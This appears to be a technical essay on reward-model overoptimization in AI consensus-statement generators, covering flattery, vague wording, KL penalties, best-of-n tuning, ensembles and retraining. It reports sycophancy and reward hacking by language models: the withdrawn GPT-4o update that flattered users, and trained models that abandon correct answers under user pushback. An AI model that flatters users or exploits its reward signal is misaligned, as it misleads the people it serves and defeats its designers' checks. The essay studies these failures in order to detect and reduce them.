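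The predictor need not be wrong for any of this to happen. Shapira and colleagues consider pairs in which one response agrees with the user's mistaken belief and the other corrects it. They take the log-odds with which raters prefer the agreeing response and average them over such pairs. If the average is positive, a reward model that reproduces the raters' preferences exactly will score agreement higher on average, and light optimization will then produce more of it. A more accurate reward model would only copy the preference more faithfully. (Averaging log-odds means that raters can mildly prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce no such bias, if they reject it very strongly in a few.)

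To see how often this happens, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n selection produced more agreement as $n$ grew. On the rest it produced less, so on this evidence optimization reduces flattery more often than it increases it.

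The same formula can be used for consensus statements, because $g$ can stand for flattery, hedging or anything else a designer can count. The percentages don't apply, since a view about speed limits is rarely plainly false and the predictor is supposed to reward agreement with the participants.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, without testing it, that the bias is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the responses, because that person tends to favour answers that match their own belief. In consensus generators, the people who write the opinions also rate the statements by design.

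### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, shows how flattery can pass tests of user approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the updated model was too agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with a ChatGPT update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. It presents this as an early assessment and gives no experiment that isolates the new signal, so the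 explanation is plausible but unproven.

Before the launch, most automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small share of users tried the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to the process and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B results are good.

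Users in the test liked the model, so comparing predicted with actual approval would probably not have caught the problem. A consensus generator could fail in the same way if participants enjoyed reading that they had all made excellent points. Reading a sample of statements would take its designers little effort, and in OpenAI's case the people who had spent time with the outputs were the ones who noticed that something seemed wrong.

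### Length and affirmation in mediated groups

There is less evidence from group settings, and it is mixed. In the experiment that compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators, the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105. Length affected participants' rankings of the statements and their ratings of endorsement and quality. When Tessler and colleagues controlled for length, participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, so padding does not explain all of its lead. Outside raters also judged the machine's statements more informative, which would be unlikely if the extra words were empty.

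The comparison was with human mediators, so it can't show whether selection made the statements longer. That would require reporting the average word count at each value of n.

Tessler and colleagues also measured where each statement fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal under discussion. They used a language model to turn the texts into vectors and projected them onto an axis between the two positions. About 96% of the group statements fell within the range of their own group's opinions. This is what one would expect of a compromise, but a statement that took no position would probably land in the middle too.

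Affirmation was easier to see in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026), a study of one-to-one mediation in which 38 students prepared for a dispute between flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and eighteen talked to a professional human one. The AI affirmed the user in 36.6% of its messages, and the human mediators did so in 18.9%. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on a 5-point scale), while those who had talked to a human rated them less important (by 0.36 points). With so few students this is only suggestive, but mediation is presumably meant to make people more flexible.

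This involved no endorsement predictor. Bergen and Kraus gave GPT-4o instructions and did not train it further, though OpenAI had already trained it on human feedback. A consensus generator built on such a model may therefore flatter people before anyone optimizes it for their approval, so flattering statements alone are weak evidence of overoptimization. A rate of flattery that rises with n, starting from single samples by the same generator, is better evidence.

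In a second study with 22 students, the mediator had new instructions to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how realistic the user's hopes were. Affirmation fell to 16.8%. A second module checked each message before it was sent. Under the original instructions, this module had rejected only 2.6% of messages, because each compliment seemed harmless by itself. Designers who check consensus statements one at a time could miss a pattern in the same way. Trust in the mediator had risen significantly in the first study, but the increase in the second was not significant, so reducing flattery may also limit gains in trust.

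### When general wording is the common ground

A hedged statement can be a good one. People who disagree about details may sincerely agree on a principle, and then the general statement is the accurate one. Dong and colleagues mention good reasons for ambiguity in law, such as leaving room for unforeseen circumstances. A group may also approve of a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could write that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which would set the agenda for a later discussion.

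A generator can be prompted to write specific text. Boehmer and colleagues instruct theirs to write a short opinion with a single, clear stance and a very high level of detail, and they set a minimum length of 8 or 10 words for most statements. They can do this because their system produces a set of statements for different parts of the population. A system that has to produce one statement for everyone would often have to choose a side if given the same instruction.

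Designers need tests that show whether a statement is general because the group agrees only in general terms or because vague wording raises its predicted endorsement.

The best-tested check is opinion exclusion, in which Bakker and colleagues withheld some participants' opinions from the generator. Those participants rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did (95% interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which is compatible with no difference.

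Bakker and colleagues report this gap for their full system, which uses 16 candidates, so it is unclear whether selection had already narrowed it. If the gap shrinks toward zero as n increases, that would be a sign of increasing blandness. This test would not detect echoing, because a statement that repeats participants' own phrases will please them more than the person whose opinion was left out, and the gap could even grow.

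A related test is to show the statement to another group with a different mix of opinions on the same question. If that group agrees with it just as much, the statement conveys little that is specific to the first group.

Counting concrete commitments requires no participants. A commitment is concrete if a reader could later check whether the council kept it. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, grade specificity separately from support for a similar reason. Their 44 students drafted policies on the minimum wage and on hiring, saw a language model's predictions of how 90 interviewees would react, and competed for a bonus that went to the drafts with the most support. A vague draft, such as one saying that the wage should be fair, might do well in such a contest, so the researchers also scored each draft from 0 to 3 for specificity and graded how well it justified its proposal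 and acknowledged other perspectives.

Finally, participants or outside readers can rate both how much they agree with a statement and how informative it is. High agreement is a worrying sign if informativeness falls as n rises.

### The tests on two statements

All three participants in the speed-limit example accepted low limits in some places, but only the second wanted lower limits on faster roads too. Here are two invented statements for them, of about the same length.

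> **A.** We all care deeply about road safety, and everyone in our group has made thoughtful points. Speed limits should be appropriate for each road and should balance safety, convenience and the environment. Councils should consider any changes carefully.

> **B.** Councils should keep speed limits low around schools and parks. We disagree about faster roads. One of us wants lower limits there to reduce pollution and deaths, and two of us would keep the current limits.

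Suppose the participants rate both statements 6, 5 and 6. The other figures in the table are also made up, to show what the tests might find.

| Test | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement in the group | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Second participant's agreement if the generator has not seen their opinion | 5 | 3 |
| Average agreement in a group that wants lower limits everywhere | 5.3 | 3.7 |
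| Concrete commitments | none | one, and one stated disagreement |
| DELTA disagreement on a 20 mph limit outside a school | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Informativeness to outside readers, from 1 to 7 | 2 | 5 |

Agreement doesn't distinguish A from B, but two other comparisons do. Without the second participant's opinion, the generator could still write A unchanged, but B would become a recommendation to leave faster roads alone, and the second participant would object. The other group would also notice that B describes people unlike themselves, whereas A could describe anyone.

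The flattery in A's first sentence needs a separate test, using the method of counterfactual pairs. The evaluator deletes the sentence, scores the statement again, and has the participants rate both versions. If only the predicted approval falls, the compliment was raising the predicted score without raising the participants' ratings. If their ratings fall too, the participants liked the compliment, and a more accurate predictor will not remove it.

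DELTA would wrongly count B, an honest report of disagreement, as completely ambiguous. In the case of a council lowering the limit on a rural road from 60 to 50 mph, B neither permits nor prohibits the change, so every rater would answer no to both questions. That makes $x$ equal to 0.5 for everyone and $d$ equal to 1, the maximum. For consensus statements, raters should be able to answer that a statement supports the case, opposes it, reports that the group is divided, or doesn't address it.

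If all three participants had written only that the right limit depends on the road, A's second sentence would describe their views fairly but still fail most of these tests. Leaving out any one participant would not change it, and most other groups would also agree with it. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check the opinions for a more specific point that everyone would accept but the statement omits. The original group probably had such a point in the low limits around schools and parks.

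## Using KL penalties and other limits on optimization

When predicted approval exceeds actual approval, or the selected statements get vaguer, designers can retrain the predictor or optimize less. Optimizing less takes less work. In reinforcement learning, developers usually do it with a KL penalty, which reduces the generator's reward as it moves away from the reference model.

### The penalized objective and its solution

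For one question and one set of opinions, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}[r(s)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r(s)$ is the predicted approval of statement $s$ and $\beta$ is the price of one nat, in units of the score. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software often computes the penalty token by token. It takes the log-probability that the current generator gives to each token, subtracts the reference model's, and multiplies by $\beta$. The predictor's score usually arrives only at the end of the text.

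The objective has an exact solution. Let

$$\pi^*(s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)\,e^{r(s)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(s) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s)} + \beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every generator, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best generator is $\pi^*$. This is the exponential weighting that PACE assumes, with $t = 1/\beta$.

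Adding a constant to every score on a question changes nothing, because $Z$ absorbs it. But doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, so a value of $\beta$ copied from another project won't have the same effect unless the two predictors' scores are equally spread out. The spread also differs between questions. If the scores on a question are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal generator raises predicted approval by $\sigma^2/\beta$, with a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$ nats. Doubling the spread therefore quadruples the divergence, whereas best-of-n selection produces about the same divergence on every question.

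### Rare exploits and common biases

In Gans's example, the generator writes a good compromise 49% of the time and an exploit 2% of the time. If the exploit scores $\Delta$ above the good compromise, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{good})} = \frac{0.02}{0.49}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

and the exploit becomes the more common of the two once $\beta$ falls below $\Delta/\log 24.5$, or about $\Delta/3.2$. In the original example $\Delta$ is 0.02, so this happens only below about 0.006. If the predictor overrated the exploit by enough to put it 1.0 ahead, it would happen at 0.31.

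| β | Actual approval, exploit 0.02 ahead | Actual approval, exploit 1.0 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.035 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 0.006 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

A wide range of penalties raises actual approval somewhat with the smaller error, but no value of $\beta$ raises it by even 0.001 with the larger one. Best-of-n selection doesn't have this problem because it uses only the ranking, so the best of four candidates has an expected approval of 0.84 in both cases.

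An exploit's rarity under the reference model gives less protection than one might hope, because the KL penalty for producing it grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. An exploit that the reference model writes once in a million samples, and that scores 1.0 higher than other statements, still dominates the output at a $\beta$ of about 0.08.

The penalty does even less about faults that are already common in the reference model, because it keeps the generator close to that model. Suppose half of the reference model's statements are vague, and the predictor scores them 0.1 higher than the specific ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, the vague share rises to 73%, with a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats. Making every statement vague would raise the divergence to 0.69 nats, still well under the 1.84 for choosing among 16 candidates. A generator built on a chatbot that already flatters its users has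 the same problem.

### Whether the penalty helps in practice

Gao and colleagues trained generators against the same proxy with several penalty strengths. At any given distance from the starting point, generators trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but the same gold scores, so the gap between the two was wider. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

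They also warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. Their training algorithm, PPO, already limits how far the generator moves from a recent version of itself. They did not know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison on actual flattery, measured by how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a separate experiment on length. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column uses the average score of several reward models.

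| | Before training | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with averaged reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 66.9 |
| Length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 219 |

The penalty removed about 41% of the increase in sycophancy and about 26% of the gain in helpfulness. That is somewhat better than reducing both by the same proportion, but an early checkpoint of the unpenalized run might have shown the same reductions. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't settle whether Gao and colleagues were right. GPT-4o preferred the penalized model to the starting model 62.8% of the time, nearly the same as the 62.3% for plain PPO.

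Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that several recent projects have dropped the KL penalty where a fixed rule checks the answers, as in mathematics. They think this is risky with a learned reward model, though they would also like to replace the penalty. Their alternative subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient of the expected reward, which steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the model barely change the score. They argue that if two similar texts get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. In their tests, this method gave a higher GPT-judged win rate than a KL penalty and stopped a small model from fooling an automatic grader of mathematics.

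The argument applies poorly to consensus statements because it assumes that similar texts have similar true rewards. Swapping "raise" for "lower" in a statement about speed limits ought to change its score a lot. The theory also doesn't cover flat maxima that are wrong. A platitude is a good candidate, since rewording it changes almost nothing.

### Very large errors

A KL penalty may not work if the predictor makes enormous mistakes too often. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $x$. It proves that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, some generators have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while their true value is no better than the reference model's.

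Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$, so that one statement in a million scores above 1,000. If a generator instead writes such statements once in a thousand samples, its average score rises by at least about one point and its KL divergence by 0.006 nats. If it writes statements scoring above a million once in a million samples, the gain is the same and the KL divergence rises by only 0.00001 nats. The penalty barely increases in either case, and at least 99.9% of the output is unchanged.

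If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to ever higher true value. Kwa and colleagues say that real errors probably violate the independence assumption. The same difference between heavy and light tails appears when a system instead keeps only outputs that score above a threshold, so switching to that method would not necessarily prevent overoptimization.

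Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models mostly found scores close to a normal distribution. A direct search also looked for token sequences with extreme scores, but using the highest-scoring one in 1% of outputs would have required a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, though light-tailed scores can still be wrong in ordinary ways.

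*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes making rare outputs common. The solution then reweights statements by a truncated power of the score instead of an exponential, and average reward is bounded at a fixed divergence. The proof covers "sub-Weibull" tails, including some heavy ones but not the $1/x^2$ tail above.

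A consensus generator can use a simpler remedy that Kwa and colleagues mention, a bounded score. Ratings stop at 7, so no prediction needs to exceed 7. Designers should bound each score before averaging, because if they bound only the average, a few absurdly high scores could still account for all of it. They could also set the cap lower, at the highest predicted score that people's ratings have confirmed. In Gans's example, a cap of 0.62 makes the exploit tie with the good compromise, however much the predictor overrates the exploit. The exploit then never exceeds 4% of the output, and actual approval rises to 0.88 as $\beta$ falls. The drawback is that the system can't distinguish between statements above the cap, some of which may be better than others.

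### Tuning best-of-n selection

The simplest way to limit selection is to keep n, the number of candidates, small, which loses little benefit if the errors are only noise. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Dubois and colleagues, who trained reward models on labels with 25% noise, about the rate at which human annotators disagree, and found that performance fell once n exceeded 16. Both DeepMind systems use n = 16, but the result comes from general language-model training.

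Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to calculate n from one set of texts that have both a predicted and a true score. Convert each predicted score to its percentile $u$, between 0 and 1, among the candidates for the same question. If $a(u)$ is the average true value at that percentile, the expected value of the best of $n$ candidates is

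$$A(n) = \int_0^1 a(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The HedgeTune algorithm finds the $n$ at which the slope of this curve is zero. A designer could instead use a spreadsheet to weight each rated statement by $nu^{n-1}$ and compute the average for every $n$ of interest.

The method relies on a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, which is too strong as stated. Suppose people approve of every statement between the 50th and 99th percentiles of predicted score and every one above the 99.99th, and reject the rest. Approval is then 49% with one candidate, 92% with five, 6% with 500 and almost 100% with 100,000. The theorem's conclusion holds for best-of-n if actual approval rises and then falls as the predicted score increases, which is probably the usual case. Computing the whole curve avoids relying on the theorem.

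A bigger limitation is that large values of $n$ put nearly all the weight on a few statements. The effective number of ratings is a fraction $(2n-1)/n^2$ of the total. Five hundred rated statements count as about 219 for n = 4, 61 for n = 16 and 10 for n = 100. Designers can reduce this problem by rating extra statements from the top of the ranking and lowering their weights to compensate.

Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune using gold reward models in place of people. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between the proxy and the true reward in the top few percent. In another, they trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. HedgeTune found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell.

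They also studied softer forms of selection. Soft best-of-n picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, so a smaller $\lambda$ makes lower-ranked candidates more likely to be chosen. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen $\lambda$ beat ordinary selection by about 10% once n passed 50. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates. When scores are percentiles, it comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal solution to the KL-penalized objective, so a system can get nearly the same effect as penalized training without training.

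Other methods penalize candidates that the reference model was unlikely to write. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that one such method never gets worse as n grows. But that method has its own setting to tune, and plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already optimal for win rate. According to the paper, plain best-of-n will probably remain the usual choice where that guarantee isn't needed.

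### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble averages the scores of several predictors, which reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. In the noise-only example, selecting the best of 16 with one predictor raises actual approval by 0.62 points. If half of the error variance is common to all predictors, averaging five of them raises the gain to 0.70, and averaging infinitely many would raise it to 0.72. With five predictors, the system has to compute 400 scores instead of 80 for five participants and 16 candidates.

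In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the ensemble reduced both sycophancy and helpfulness slightly more than the KL penalty did, but sycophancy was still far above its starting level. They also tested a method that uses disagreement between reward models to find exploits. It was weak against sycophancy, which they attribute to the models having learned the same biases from the same data. *Helping or Herding?* likewise concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it.

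Pessimistic scoring subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, such as one standard deviation of the scores across the ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a form of pessimism to best-of-n selection on grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy kept improving as n grew, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell.

Pessimism could backfire on consensus statements, which, unlike mathematics problems, don't have right answers. Different predictors will tend to give similar scores to a platitude, because nobody reacts strongly to it, and more varied scores to a concrete proposal. Suppose a proposal has an average prediction of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and a platitude has an average of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves the proposal at 4.5 and the platitude at 4.8, so the platitude wins. A designer who adopts pessimistic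 scores to avoid exploits may therefore get more hedged statements. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Stopping early

Instead of setting a penalty in advance, developers can save the generator at intervals during training and keep the version that people like best. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested a cheaper variant, in which an automatic detector of reward hacking decides when to stop. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 judged the results better than those from training with a KL penalty. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since a penalty fixed beforehand may stop optimization well before or after quality peaks.

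Using human ratings to decide when to stop optimizing is more trustworthy but much more expensive. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points between two versions takes around 160 groups, so designers can compare only a few versions. Luck will also somewhat inflate the winning version's average rating, so a new set of groups should rate that version before anyone reports its average.

### Limits on length and specificity

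Penalizing length is the obvious response when statements get longer. Lamparth and colleagues tested whether fixing one bias this way makes another worse, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning on general chatbot prompts, using a public reward model and a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.02$. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open trivia questions (TriviaQA), where the model also had to estimate how likely its answer was to be correct.

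| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model less accurate on trivia and a little more confident. Training without the length penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both effects. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

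Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. They expected something like this because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to favour confident text. The results fit that account only loosely. Confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so most of the overconfidence came from worse answers. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda = 8$ is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make other aspects of the output worse, but it is less clear how this happens.

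Their theory gives a more general reason to expect side effects. In a simple model with normally distributed features and a reward that adds them up, removing the reward for length changes the average of any other feature by

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\ \text{feature})}{\beta}$$

where the covariance is over the reference model's output. Whatever tends to accompany length in the generator's writing declines with it, and whatever accompanies brevity increases.

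Longer consensus statements probably contain more concrete commitments. Suppose that among a generator's candidates, every ten extra words go with 0.3 more commitments. A penalty that shortens statements by 20 words would then also remove 0.6 commitments. It would cut the padding but produce the short, bland statements that Tessler and colleagues worried about. Requiring specificity could also have side effects, perhaps by favouring details that nobody in the group mentioned, but Lamparth and colleagues did not test such a requirement.

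Because the side effects depend on the generator, checking the corrected predictor on a fixed collection of texts can't reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all look identical on such a collection, even to someone who knows the true quality of every text in it. Looking at what the optimized generator writes, and measuring several features at once, does separate them. (If the collection comes from the reference model itself, reweighting it by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives a fair estimate, as long as the optimized generator doesn't concentrate on texts that are rare in the collection.)

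They found the same problem when they re-tested two published corrections with best-of-n selection. One correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. But best-of-n selects among responses to the same prompt, and there the four strongest reward models came to prefer shorter answers on one benchmark, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. Final performance got worse in some cases and better in others. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. They have in mind cases like Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterfactual training, after which disagreement on sycophancy rose slightly.

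Length is also linked to flattery. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage flattery in some settings, though it did not in the training experiment.

A filter avoids some of this. Instead of subtracting points for length, the system can discard candidates outside a band around the typical length and select among the rest, so that selection can't favour long or very short statements. It can also discard candidates with no concrete commitment or stated disagreement. The drawback is that the predictor has fewer candidates to select from, about five if a third of 16 pass.

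### A procedure for choosing n or β

1. Start with best-of-n selection and n = 4, and go above 16, the number Bakker and colleagues tested with participants, only if ratings support it. The case for starting lower rests on worked examples and on experiments with chatbots.
2. Convert the predictor's scores to the rating scale and cap them at the highest level that ratings have confirmed. This step rests on theory.
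3. Filter the candidates by length and for at least one commitment or stated disagreement. No experiment has tested this on consensus statements, and the reason for preferring a filter to a penalty comes from chatbot training.
4. Have new groups rate a few hundred candidates, including extra ones from the top of the ranking, and estimate actual approval at each n from the percentiles. Khalaf and colleagues tested this calculation only against gold reward models.
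5. Take the smallest n whose estimated approval is within about 0.1 points of the highest. Then have fresh groups compare its statements with single samples, as Bakker and colleagues did.
6. At the chosen n and at n = 1, measure length, commitments, flattery and stated certainty. If one improves and another gets worse, treat the correction as unfinished. The evidence that this happens comes from chatbots.
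7. If sampling is too slow and the generator needs reinforcement learning, set $\beta$ near $\sigma^2/g$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of group scores on a typical question and $g$ is the gain in predicted approval at the chosen n. In the noise-only example with n = 16, that is 0.5/1.25, or 0.4. Stop training when predicted approval has risen by $g$, whatever the KL divergence, and have people compare the result with the best-of-n statements. Matching on predicted approval rests on Stiennon and colleagues' summaries and on Gao and colleagues' gold model, where reinforcement learning at first needed a larger predicted gain than selection to do equally well.
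8. Repeat steps 4 to 6 after any change to the generator or the predictor. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can succeed with one reference model and fail with another.

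## Retraining on new ratings and leaving the last choice to people

A smaller n or a stronger penalty makes the predictor's errors less harmful but doesn't remove them. To correct the errors, designers need people to rate the kinds of statements the predictor misjudges, which are rare in the original training data.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* how a reward model becomes outdated. It is trained on texts that the generator wrote before optimization. Optimization then changes the generator's output until the reward model is scoring texts unlike its training data. In Gans's example, a hundred randomly chosen statements contain about two exploits, but a hundred statements that each beat 15 other candidates contain about 28.

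### The retraining loop

1. Recruit new participants, have them write opinions on a question, and sample candidates from the current generator.
2. Show them the candidates with the highest predicted approval and a few random ones, in random order and without labels. The top candidates reveal what the predictor overrates. The random ones can reveal good statements that it underrates.
3. Add the new ratings to the old ones and train the predictor again.
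4. Choose n again, because the old value suited the old predictor.
5. Test the new system on people and questions that played no part in the earlier steps.
6. Repeat until the improvement no longer justifies the cost.

Bakker and colleagues went through most of this loop twice. In the first round they had no predictor, so participants rated whatever the prompted language model wrote. In the second, participants rated only statements that the first predictor had ranked first out of 16. The researchers recruited new people for every session to get a wide range of opinions. After the second round, they combined the ratings from both rounds and trained the predictor and the generator again, starting each from the original Chinchilla.

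The researchers stopped there because accuracy had risen by only about one percentage point and another round would have been expensive. (The £46,000 cost of the study includes the final evaluations.)

That one-point gain is weak evidence that retraining reduced overoptimization. The second predictor had 57% more training pairs than the first, so the gain could have come from the extra data rather than the newer statements. The accuracy test was also poorly suited to the problem, because it mixed statements from all four systems in the comparison experiment. With two statements from each system, only one pair in 28 compared two statements that the predictor had selected. If retraining had raised accuracy by 10 points on such pairs and changed nothing else, overall accuracy would have risen by less than 0.4 points.

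The researchers also did not measure accuracy at different values of n. A predictor that had stopped overrating one rare kind of statement could get almost the same result on this test but be much safer with 100 candidates. It is also possible that the whole gain came from easy pairs, in which case the predictor may be little safer with that many candidates.

### Experiments with repeated rounds

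More recent studies test the loop directly, but on general chatbot training and with reward models or language models in place of human raters.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose one answer from each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy on these choices and optimized the language model against it. They compared using data from only the latest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and everything collected so far. After four rounds, using everything worked best, but all three methods beat a single round, in which the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats.

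By the fourth round, training on all the ratings used four times as much data as the other two methods, so its lead doesn't show that old ratings are as useful as new ones. With equal amounts of data, mixing old and new ratings was only slightly better than using new ones alone. Either way, the practical advice is to keep all the ratings.

More training data helps even when none of it comes from models optimized against a proxy. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained proxies only on pairs from models that had not yet been optimized this way. They then measured what share of the predicted gain from selection had no matching gain in the gold score. With the best of 64 responses, the share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

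#### Restarting the generator

If the system uses reinforcement learning, its designers must also decide which version of the generator to start each round from. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the reference model was most reliable. When they continued from the previous round's model, it didn't recover from early overoptimization, even though the later proxies were better. Starting partway between the previous round's starting and finishing points worked better, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Best-of-n selection doesn't require this choice because it doesn't change the generator.

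Continuing to train the same models can work if the updates are small and frequent. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) adjusted both models after every 64 simulated choices and never restarted. Earlier methods of this kind had collapsed after a while, but they prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal. Their full method also uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which pairs of responses to ask about. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched a single round of training on 200,000.

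They also tested a version closer to the loop above. It retrains on all the data and restarts the generator after every 25,600 choices. One such period uses more than twice as many comparisons as the 2022 consensus predictor had in total. Shorter periods work better but require more computing, though a public consultation would probably run out of raters before it ran out of computing.

#### What retraining leaves behind

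In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth with every method. The methods for reusing data differed most between 50 and 200 nats. Selecting from 16 candidates uses only 1.84 nats. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a lightly optimized consensus generator probably has less to gain from retraining than these results suggest.

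Retraining might make some errors worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the generator influences what the next reward model learns, because it writes the texts that model trains on. In their theory, a generator trained without accounting for this influence can exploit a blind spot in the reward model and produce feedback that reinforces it. Their small simulations suggest that this is most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want.

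The proposed remedy adjusts for changes in the reward model's predictions at its last update. The simplest version deducts further points from a text whose score has just fallen, on the assumption that the score is still too high. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, a judge preferred the corrected system's answers on 242 questions and the standard system's on 201, with 374 ties. This advantage is small, and without a comparison to a reward model that was never retrained, it doesn't show that retraining had done any harm.

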